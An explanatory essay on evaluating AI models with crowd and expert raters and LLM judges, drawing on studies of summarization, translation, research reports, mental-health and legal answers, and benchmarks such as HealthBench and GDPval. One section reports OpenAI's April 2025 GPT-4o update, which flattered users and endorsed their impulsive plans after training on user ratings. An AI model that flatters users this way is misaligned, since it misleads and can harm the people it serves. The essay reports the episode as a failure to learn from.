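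Researchers often correct such correlations for noise in the human ratings by dividing them by the square root of the panel's reliability. For coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033 (0.030/0.91), because the crowd's averages were already reliable.

Ranking the 16 summarization programs by the crowd's average scores would also have put them in close to random order. Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the programs' averages. These differences accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only 0.6% to 1.2% in the crowd's. Random scores would give about 0.9% (15/1,599), because the averages would still differ slightly by chance.

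Which article a summary came from accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% expected by chance. Crowdworkers evidently gave higher scores to all the summaries of some articles, perhaps because those stories were easier to follow or more interesting. Narayanan does not identify the cause but rules out summary length, which barely correlated with the crowd's scores. Narayanan also rules out a halo effect as the main explanation, because crowdworkers who applied one overall impression to all four qualities should still have matched the experts on overall quality, and that correlation was only 0.07.

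This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They scored the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers scored them once and alone. The experts agreed less than the crowdworkers in the first round (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49), but their alpha rose to 0.71 in the second. Some of what looks like expertise may therefore come from seeing colleagues' scores. Narayanan also stresses that the result comes from one dataset and one family of judges, and that it supports no conclusion about who was more skilled.

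Some indirect evidence supports the experts' ratings. An LLM judge that took no part in their second round ranked the summaries much as they did, although the judge and the experts could share the same preferences. The experts' consistency scores also varied between articles no more than chance would predict. Narayanan argues that a measure of consistency should behave this way, because consistency depends on whether a summary matches its article and not on what the article is about. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because some articles may be harder to summarise accurately than others.

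Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate LLM judges. Only SummEval had two separate panels of raters, enough raters on each item and several competing systems. Most of the others used a single pool of raters, and some published only combined scores, so nobody can use them to check whether a different panel would have changed the results.

### Professional translators

The closest precedent comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate translations from an annual competition whose official ranking relied largely on crowdsourced scores. The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, which the official ranking had not shown.

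For these translations, some automatic measures followed the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowd's ratings did, so they were a better low-cost substitute for the professionals than crowd workers were. Narayanan points out that this is the SummEval result in another field, five years earlier.

Here too, the procedure differed as well as the raters. The professionals saw the whole document and marked individual errors by type and severity, while the crowd gave each translation a single score. Someone who has to point to each mistake will probably find more of them, whatever their training. Both comparisons show that an expert evaluation can reverse a crowd's ranking, but we can't tell from either how the crowd would have ranked the systems using the experts' procedure.

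### How close the expert is to the question

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of experts, those who knew the field and those who had written the question themselves. The study, from the Allen Institute for AI, checked the LLM judge in ScholarQA-CS2, a test of AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports.

The judge scores a report on four qualities. Relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Coverage is the share of points on a list of necessary points that the report includes. The other two scores measure how many of the report's claims are fully supported by their sources, and how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.

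Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. In the "near-expert" condition, the four computer scientists evaluated reports on questions they had picked as within or near their expertise. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and evaluated reports on those. The table shows how often the expert and the judge reached the same verdict on a pair of reports, including ties.

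| What they judged | Near-experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Deep experts agreed with the LLM judge more often than near-experts did about relevance, but less often about which report was better. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment. If so, a developer who validated the judge with near-experts would overestimate how well it matches specialists' assessments.

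The samples are too small to establish this. Agreement on relevance rose from 26 of 60 pairs to 41 of 75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Chance could even more easily explain the fall in overall agreement. These calculations treat every pair as independent, but each question had three pairs and all the verdicts came from five people, so the real uncertainty is greater. Rank correlation, a second measure of agreement on relevance, fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

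The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems changed. Hwang and colleagues lost access to Elicit, a research assistant, and replaced it with Falcon. The judge had favored Elicit's reports much more than the experts had, and excluding those reports in an earlier round raised overall agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%. Removing Elicit should therefore have raised agreement in the deep-expert condition, unless the judge and the experts disagreed as much about Falcon's reports. Agreement fell instead, which makes the drop slightly more convincing than the raw figures suggest.

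A follow-up by Hwang and colleagues gives better evidence that depth of knowledge affects how raters behave. It revisited 151 cases in which an expert and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The experts saw the judge's reasoning, where it was available, and could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Deep experts and near-experts both kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts usually called the difference subjective. Reviewers who see an AI system's opinion before answering may therefore defer to it most on topics just outside their own field.

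The wording of the task made a larger difference than the depth of expertise. When near-experts chose the report they preferred, their choices matched the judge's coverage scores on 25% of pairs. The match rose to 58% when the same people rated the coverage of the same reports directly, and the rank correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.49. Deep experts showed a similar rise in matches, but their correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.21. So an expert's overall preference was a poor guide to the same expert's opinion of what a report had left out. A developer who wants to know about omissions would gain more by asking raters about them than by finding even more specialised raters.

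### Kinder crowds

Ratings of emotional support have an obvious bias in one direction, unlike the crowd's scores in SummEval. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People, not chatbots, wrote the supportive replies.

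Three communication specialists scored the replies on 21 measures, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's feelings or gave unwanted advice, using the same questions and scales that crowdworkers had used. The crowdworkers' average score was higher on 18 of the 21 measures.

In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The specialists considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but the other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the specialists considered dismissive. No two specialists disagreed in that way.

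The order of the replies must therefore have changed as well as the general level of the scores, though Kumar and colleagues did not publish a ranking. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median was 0.58 between pairs of specialists, 0.60 between the specialists and an LLM judge, and 0.33 between the specialists and the crowd. The crowd's higher scores explain part of its lower agreement with the specialists, since this statistic also falls when one group scores everything higher.

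Kumar and colleagues suggest that laypeople give supporters credit for good intentions, while specialists judge the words. However, the specialists had reasons to be consistent, since all three coauthored the study and one had trained with another.

For nine of the measures, Kumar and colleagues could compare the specialists' and the crowd's scores with those of the people who received the support. The crowd was closer to the recipients than the specialists were on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suspect that politeness may have raised both the recipients' and the crowd's scores. But if the aim is to measure whether someone felt understood, that person's report is the natural standard. The specialists were worse than the crowd at predicting this report, though better at judging whether a reply followed the principles of good supportive communication.

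In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had specialists in dietetics and mental health choose the better of two AI answers. An LLM judge made the same overall choice as the specialists 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 had agreed with ordinary Arena voters on about 76% of pairs. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but it suggests that a judge that agrees with general voters won't necessarily agree with specialists.

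### Arena's Expert leaderboard

In November 2025, Arena introduced an Expert leaderboard, which seems to offer a similar comparison on a much larger scale. General and Expert ratings differ in LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which compares them for 139 models using data from 1 December 2025 with style control.

| Model | General rating | Expert rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
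| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

On the general leaderboard, Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude, so voters would choose Claude about 49 times in 100. On the Expert leaderboard, Claude was 105 points ahead, so voters would choose it about 65 times in 100.

Models that reason at length before answering tended to do better on the Expert leaderboard, gaining a median of 15 points while other models lost a median of 9. But the version of Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning gained more than the version with it, and Google's small open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points.

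LMArena selects the prompts for the leaderboard, not the voters. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* says the leaderboard includes the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth of reasoning and specificity, whereas a help page describes them as prompts "created by expert contributors". Neither mentions any check on the voters' qualifications, yet LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards.

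Someone who asks a detailed question about enzyme kinetics probably knows some biochemistry, so the Expert voters are likely to be better informed than average, though some may be students who copied a question from a problem set. Harder questions could also change the ranking even if the voters were the same people, because a model that is no better than another at recipes may be much better at biochemistry. The 105-point gap could come from better voters, harder questions or both.

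This uncertainty also applies to the eight leaderboards for occupational fields that Arena introduced at the same time, including one for medicine and healthcare. Arena assigns prompts to them by subject, so the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril would belong under medicine, even though the visitor who asked it has no medical training and voted for the wrong answer.

Scale Labs, which belongs to Scale AI, sorted users of its comparison platform into 12 groups of professions, based on the most recent job title on each user's résumé. A job title is weak evidence of expertise on a particular question. But with such records, a company could collect votes on the same set of medical answers from doctors and from everyone else, and see whether the winner changed. Readers of Arena's published comparison can't separate doctors' votes from everyone else's.

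### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between ordinary users' ratings and the doubts of its own expert testers. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version, and OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good. But some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

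OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The model flattered users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it was wrong to release the update and concluded that the new signal from users had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

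The users' ratings were not simply mistaken, since people may well have enjoyed the answers they rated. The harm came from many such answers over time, which a vote on a single answer is badly suited to capture. The testers had compared many models and could tell that this one behaved differently. But they had not identified the fault as sycophancy, and a vague feeling is hard to weigh against a favourable experiment.

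One episode can't show that testers are usually right. The public heard about these doubts because the release went badly, and testers may have had similar doubts about other releases that went well. To learn how much weight such doubts deserve, a company would have to record them before every release and compare them with what happened afterwards. The testers were also specialists in how chatbots behave, not in medicine or law, so the case doesn't show what a subject specialist would have added.

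### Where expertise made little difference

Expertise changes some judgments much less than others. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts who had written the question agreed with the judge about coverage and the relevance of citations almost exactly as often as experts who only knew the field. Anyone who reads a cited passage can often see whether it relates to the claim.

On 4 of the 21 measures of emotional support, the crowd agreed with the specialists at least as well as a typical pair of specialists agreed with each other. One was whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, for which the kappa was 0.70 between the crowd and the specialists and 0.53 between two specialists. The others were relevance, fluency, and whether the reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because Kumar and colleagues used the middle score of three specialists,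 which is steadier than one specialist's score. The crowdworkers who rated warmth also received up to an hour of training.

Berkeley students who checked answers with a search engine usually chose the same answer as Arena's voters. The typical change on Arena's Expert leaderboard is also small. Reasoning models gain a median of 15 points, which raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated model from 50% to about 52%.

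Expertise probably matters least when one answer is obviously better. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison of the institute's own system with Perplexity, which the experts ranked first and last, pairs of experts agreed 73% of the time and the LLM judge matched the experts 84% of the time. For the two best systems, the figures were 55% and 43%. Hwang and colleagues did not test generalists, but a panel of them would have had a much better chance of picking the right winner in the first comparison than in the second. A study that compares a strong model with a very weak one can therefore make generalists look like adequate substitutes for experts.

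However, large differences in accuracy aren't always obvious. The crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment penalised even absurd errors much less than the graduates did, and the crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' comparison mentioned factuality less often than the specialists did.

### The price of an expert ranking

Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour. An expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, which comes to about $25, or $8 for each of the three pairs. Rating the separate qualities as well took 90 minutes and would cost about $46. The crowdworkers who scored SummEval's summaries earned an average of $12 an hour, and Arena's voters are unpaid.

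Small expert panels can detect large differences cheaply. When two models are about equal, the margin of error on one model's share of the votes is roughly 0.98/√n, where n is the number of votes. With one vote on each of 96 pairs, the margin is 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a model that experts prefer 60% of the time from one they prefer half the time. At $8 a pair, that would cost less than $800.

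Ranking the best models takes many more ratings. Arena's top two models in November 2026 were so close that the leader would win only 51 votes in 100. Reducing the margin of error to 1 percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons for a single pair of models, which would cost nearly $80,000 at the same rate. At the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues allowed for some lawyers, it would cost about four times as much. Developers who can afford only a few hundred expert ratings can learn whether experts reverse a clear result from the crowd, but not which of two nearly equal models experts prefer.

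Paying more for expert raters doesn't always make ratings more reliable. In SummEval, a single expert's scores for consistency with the article were much more reliable than a single crowdworker's (0.90 against 0.50), but the expert's scores for relevance were slightly less reliable (0.45 against 0.48). Consistency is the closest of the four rated qualities to factual accuracy, so a small budget for experts may help most there, although the experts' second round of scoring makes it hard to be sure.

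A language model can do some of the work of writing a rubric. Hwang and colleagues asked their five experts to rank three lists of the points a good answer should contain. People had written one list, a language model had written another from its own knowledge, and the third combined points that a model had drawn from many reports. The combined list won 70% of its comparisons, and the human-written list won 28%. An expert who checks and corrects such a draft might produce a better rubric in less time than one who writes it from scratch.

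A developer can also have generalists rate everything and ask experts to rate a sample of the same pairs under the same instructions. If the two groups choose the same winners by similar margins, more expert ratings are unlikely to change the result. If they don't, the generalists' ratings can't be trusted for those questions. The sample should be random and include pairs on which the generalists all agreed, because sending experts only the disputed pairs, though cheaper, would miss cases in which every generalist accepted the same plausible mistake.

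## When qualified raters disagree

Suppose a developer has hired two dermatologists who both passed a long test of gold items. One scores an answer about the pink bump 8 out of 10, and the other scores it 3. Developers usually record the average, 5.5. Whether that makes sense depends on why they disagree.

When two dermatologists score the same answer differently, one of them may have made a mistake, such as reading "six weeks" where the answer said "six months". Mistakes are the easiest cause of disagreement to recognise, because the dermatologist will change the score once someone points to the line. Averaging over many raters shrinks the effect of independent mistakes, but in a small panel the median is less affected by a single mistake. If three dermatologists give scores of 2, 2 and 9, and the 9 is a mistake, the mean is 4.3 and the median is 2.

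Experts can also agree about an answer's qualities but weigh them differently. Say two dermatologists both rate an answer 9 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. If accuracy makes up 80% of one's overall score and 40% of the other's, their overall scores are 7.8 and 5.4. The average, 6.6, is what someone who counted accuracy for 60% would have given. Nobody chose that weighting, which depends on who was on the panel. A developer can detect this disagreement by asking experts to rate each quality separately, since those ratings will match. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many split votes on chatbot answers to differences over how long an answer should be, how to organise it and when to refuse a request.

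Professional standards differ too. One dermatologist may believe that a chatbot should never suggest a diagnosis, while another may believe that patients need to hear why a visit is urgent. When standards cause the disagreement, the same person is stricter on the same point in answer after answer, can state the rule behind it, and keeps to the rule after hearing the other side. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist matched the test's reference labels on all 50 cancer cases, and another matched them on 34. The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only 1 of the 10 labels for insufficient information. This oncologist may have judged by preferred clinical practice instead of the test's strict definitions.

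Qualified raters may also disagree because the question has no single right answer. If someone asks about a bump on their skin without mentioning their age or any earlier skin cancer, two good dermatologists may imagine different patients. Each will usually accept that the other's score is reasonable, and might give a different score a month later. An average of 5.5 would make the answer look mediocre, when it may be excellent for one patient and dangerous for another.

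*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation. Averaging removes only the random part. The survey cites a finding that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A developer should therefore have each expert score some answers twice. If one dermatologist's two scores for the same answer differ as much as scores from two different dermatologists, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement.

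### A ranking that no expert holds

Average ratings can mislead most when raters have different standards. Suppose three answers all tell the person with the bump to see a doctor within two weeks. Answer A adds nothing else, answer B adds that the bump could be a melanoma and explains why, and answer C adds only that several things can cause such bumps. A cautious dermatologist dislikes any mention of a possible diagnosis, while one who values candor dislikes answers that omit it.

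| Answer | Cautious dermatologist | Candid dermatologist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advice only | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B: advice and possible diagnosis | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C: advice and a vague remark | 7 | 7 | 7 |

C has the highest average, but neither dermatologist would choose it. A and B have the same average, even though neither dermatologist considers them equal. Adding equal numbers of both kinds of dermatologist wouldn't change the averages, but if 70 out of 100 were cautious, A would have the highest average, at 7.2.

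C may still be a sensible compromise, since both dermatologists think it is fairly good. But choosing a compromise is a policy decision, and a developer who reports only the averages presents that decision as a measurement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Psychiatrists disagreed in much this way in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems of varying severity, and GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 responses. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each one. They used the same detailed rubric and had practised with it together for 90 minutes.

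The table gives the intraclass correlations for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three. Researchers often call anything below 0.40 poor.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (clarity about the AI's limits) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
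| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues report the widest divergence on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from one another by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. In the detailed figures, the deviation was marginally higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

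In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest scores, asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was lenient if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a person who gets a cold reply may close the chat and not ask for help again. Psychiatrist C, who gave the lowest scores overall, stressed users' cultural background and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to.

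Psychiatrists A and C used different rules to score boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, reserving high scores for responses that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's rule.

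Part of this disagreement seems to come from an unclear rubric, although Jafari and colleagues regard it as a conflict of values that no rubric could remove. If they had asked separately whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended professional help, A and C would probably have agreed on both almost every time. They would still have disagreed about which of these a chatbot must do, but the developer would have known exactly what they disagreed about.

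The low correlations also make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because intraclass correlations are lower when the responses are similar in quality. Most of these responses scored fairly well, and the psychiatrists' average ratings were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Adding some very poor responses would have raised the correlations even if the psychiatrists had rated the original responses exactly the same.

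The harm scores are hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later treat high harm scores as signs of greater danger. Rater C's harm scores averaged more than 4.7, so C thought the responses were either very safe or very dangerous. Jafari and colleagues' description of C as consistently strict depends on high scores meaning danger.

A panel of three is too small to show whether a rater's scores reflect a school of thought or personal habits. C may represent many psychiatrists who emphasise culture, or very few. All three raters trained in the United States. Each scored every response only once, so some of their disagreement may come from inconsistency in each rater's own scoring. Jafari and colleagues claim only to have shown that serious disagreement can occur, and they ask for replication with other panels.

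They have since polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. The announcement gives no figures for the split, and the psychiatrists were attending a talk about experts disagreeing. Still, the poll makes it less likely that the original three were simply an unusual combination. Jafari said that averaging such scores steers a model toward behavior that no one considers ideal.

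### Lawyers' preferences against rubrics

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from how they used the scale, since A's scores averaged about half a point higher than C's. Choosing the better of two responses avoids that problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts who judged paintings agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores, but their agreement doesn't show that they chose the right paintings.

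Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" documents for each of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as analysing a deposition or revising an indemnification clause. This gave them an intended order to check the lawyers' judgments against. The 51 lawyers chose between pairs of documents on some tasks, and on others scored each document against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

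| Result | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. It shows a much larger gap than the individual comparisons do because it pools the judgments of many lawyers, with between 11 and 23 comparing each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers are each right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

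Pooling rubric scores helped much less. All the lawyers on a task used the same rubric, so adding more lawyers couldn't make up for a rubric that awarded no points for what distinguished the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, they scored the same about three-quarters of the time.

The result depends on what the three levels represent. The instructions to Claude varied six qualities together: analytical depth, precision (attention to exact wording), completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. Accuracy was not one of them, so an "excellent" document could misstate the law. The levels also differed in more than polish, because depth and completeness are matters of substance.

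The documents differed most visibly in length. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so choosing the longer one would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference. They had Claude rewrite the lower-level document so that it was longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The share of choices that favoured the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else. Then

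0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

and L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. By this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. With documents of equal length, they would choose the excellent one 57% of the time, not much more than the 54% for rubrics. The calculation is rough, because the rewriting may have changed other qualities, and lawyers may have valued longer documents for the analysis they contained. The comparison with rubrics is looser still, since Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring on the rewritten documents.

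The design therefore probably favours preferences. A lawyer choosing between two documents can respond to any difference between them, including length, while a lawyer using a rubric can award points only for what it lists. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent documents and 1.9 from intermediate ones, for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. If those deductions were right, the "excellent" documents contained more faults. But removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric results, so penalties don't explain why those results were so poor.

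The results by experience are another reason to be careful about treating the intended order as the right one. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice matched it in 74% of their pairwise choices, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 56%. The senior group had just seven people, who may have been less careful or less impressed by documents that looked thorough.

### The case for rubrics

A rubric shows a developer what was wrong with a document, while a lawyer's choice between two documents shows only which one the lawyer preferred. The rubric can be specific enough that polish adds nothing to the score. For example, one criterion might be whether an answer about chest pain includes advice to call an ambulance. Anyone can later check how the score was reached, and an LLM judge can apply the same criterion to the next model.

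HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric for medical answers. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 of the criteria. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They agreed in the other 77.5%, but two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, because 77% of all judgments were "met". If every case is treated as having two raters, Cohen's kappa is (0.775 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.36. On HealthBench's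 own measure, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, agreement between physicians is 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and HealthBench's LLM judge is in the same range.

The physicians disagreed for a different reason than the psychiatrists did. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, while 81.8% depended on the particular case. Other physicians had already marked which questions lacked necessary information and which involved real medical uncertainty. The raters split 28.0% of the time when information was missing, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

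Surprisingly, questions without a settled medical answer didn't produce extra disagreement. Perhaps the criteria help, since physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree on whether an answer admitted the uncertainty. The effect of missing information is more useful to a developer, who can add the patient's age and history to the question, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but this can't be checked because no physician judged the same case twice. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-read the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

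Agreement between experts also depends on which model's answers they are judging. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians apply the same rubrics to answers from 23 model runs. The groups' agreement was low in about 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in 29% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6. A reliability figure measured on one model's answers may therefore not apply to another model's.

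Rubrics also require experts to write down what they value, which they may not fully know. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model predict how each of nine experts would score business proposals. They edited the model with a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. For one expert, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. The criteria may have left out much of what drove the scores, or they may have been rationalisations, since the experts wrote them after scoring. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria.

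Experts also changed their own scores when Lin and colleagues had them re-score some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. Lin and colleagues do not report the number of scores, which could be as few as eight.

### An hour for each comparison

Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took about two minutes to choose between two documents, while professionals in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took more than an hour. *GDPval*, an OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals contributed tasks from their own work and a finished product for each. Others in the same occupation then compared that product with AI models' attempts, without labels showing which was which.

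Two professionals agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues record a verdict H as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie, and define agreement as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one rater declares a tie and another a win, they count as half agreeing. Random verdicts would give 50% agreement if nobody declared ties and 56% if wins, losses and ties were equally common, so the experts agreed only moderately, even after an hour of attention. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. This pattern fits the Allen Institute's finding that experts agreed only 55% of the time about the two best research systems. When other professionals reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

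Professionals can agree much more than this. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), agreement between experts on the overall usefulness of AI-written literature reviews reached 0.861. The task may have been clearer, or the reviews may have differed more from one another.

Presentation mattered to the GDPval professionals too. Of the 2025 models they judged, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its work, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. It is fair to count presentation when judging a slide deck, because clients need to be able to read it. But developers can't learn from the win rate which model makes fewer errors. They can learn this roughly from the professionals' written reasons, which Patwardhan and colleagues used to sort each model's losses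 by cause. Asking raters for reasons provides some of the information a rubric would, without requiring anyone to list every criterion in advance.

### Adjudication, discussion and reporting the spread

In adjudication, another expert reads the conflicting verdicts, ideally with the reasons for them, and decides. This works well when a rater has made a mistake, because the adjudicator can point to what the rater misread. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions. At least three physicians adjudicated each case over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

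When raters' standards differ, an adjudicator can only choose one, and the final label hides the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues oppose adjudication of their psychiatrists' scores for this reason. They argue that it assumes a correct answer that discussion could reveal, and quote psychiatrist B: "There's no blood test for a good response." But they did not try adjudication. An adjudicator might have noticed that psychiatrists A and C were applying different tests for boundaries, and could have asked for a clearer rubric instead of choosing between their scores.

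Experts can also discuss their scores and then score again. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person. Discussion can correct mistakes and bring out missing information, but it can also produce conformity. The SummEval experts agreed much more after seeing each other's scores, and nobody knows how much of that increase came from more accurate scoring. A developer could test this by including gold items in both rounds. If agreement rises but accuracy on the gold items doesn't, the experts are probably conforming. The developer should keep the first-round scores in either case.

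Reporting the spread means publishing the individual verdicts, or at least how many experts gave each one. "Two dermatologists would approve this answer and one considers it dangerous" is more useful than an average of 6. The spread also matters for testing LLM judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that judges often appear to match or surpass people when they are compared with pooled human labels. When it compared judges and individual people on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks it examined.

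Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and recording that approach with each score. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't do this, because they don't know who will use it next. Jafari and colleagues also recommend having a person review answers that experts disagree on. Xu and Jurgens describe models that predict each rater's verdict, or the whole distribution of verdicts, instead of a single label. A reward model of this kind could show a developer that half the experts would object to an answer with a good average score.

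When qualified raters disagree, someone must still decide what the chatbot will say, and the disagreement doesn't make every rater's view legitimate. If one pharmacist in three calls a dose safe, the developer should find out who is right instead of just reporting the split.

Measuring disagreement among qualified raters requires enough raters per case. In 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, only two physicians had judged the answer, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell which verdict most physicians would share. With 2,000 judgments, a developer could have two physicians judge each of 1,000 cases or five judge each of 400, but only the second option would show whether one physician dissented or physicians were more widely divided.

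## Answers beyond the rater's own ability

When two pharmacists disagree, a developer can usually find a third who knows more. This stops working when the model knows more than any of them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, named the right disease in 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

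Suppose Microsoft had instead asked one of those physicians to rate the system's answers, and the physician approved only diagnoses that matched their own. The physician would have approved 36% of the diagnoses from a system that was always right, and all of the diagnoses from a system that copied the physician's answers, including the mistakes.

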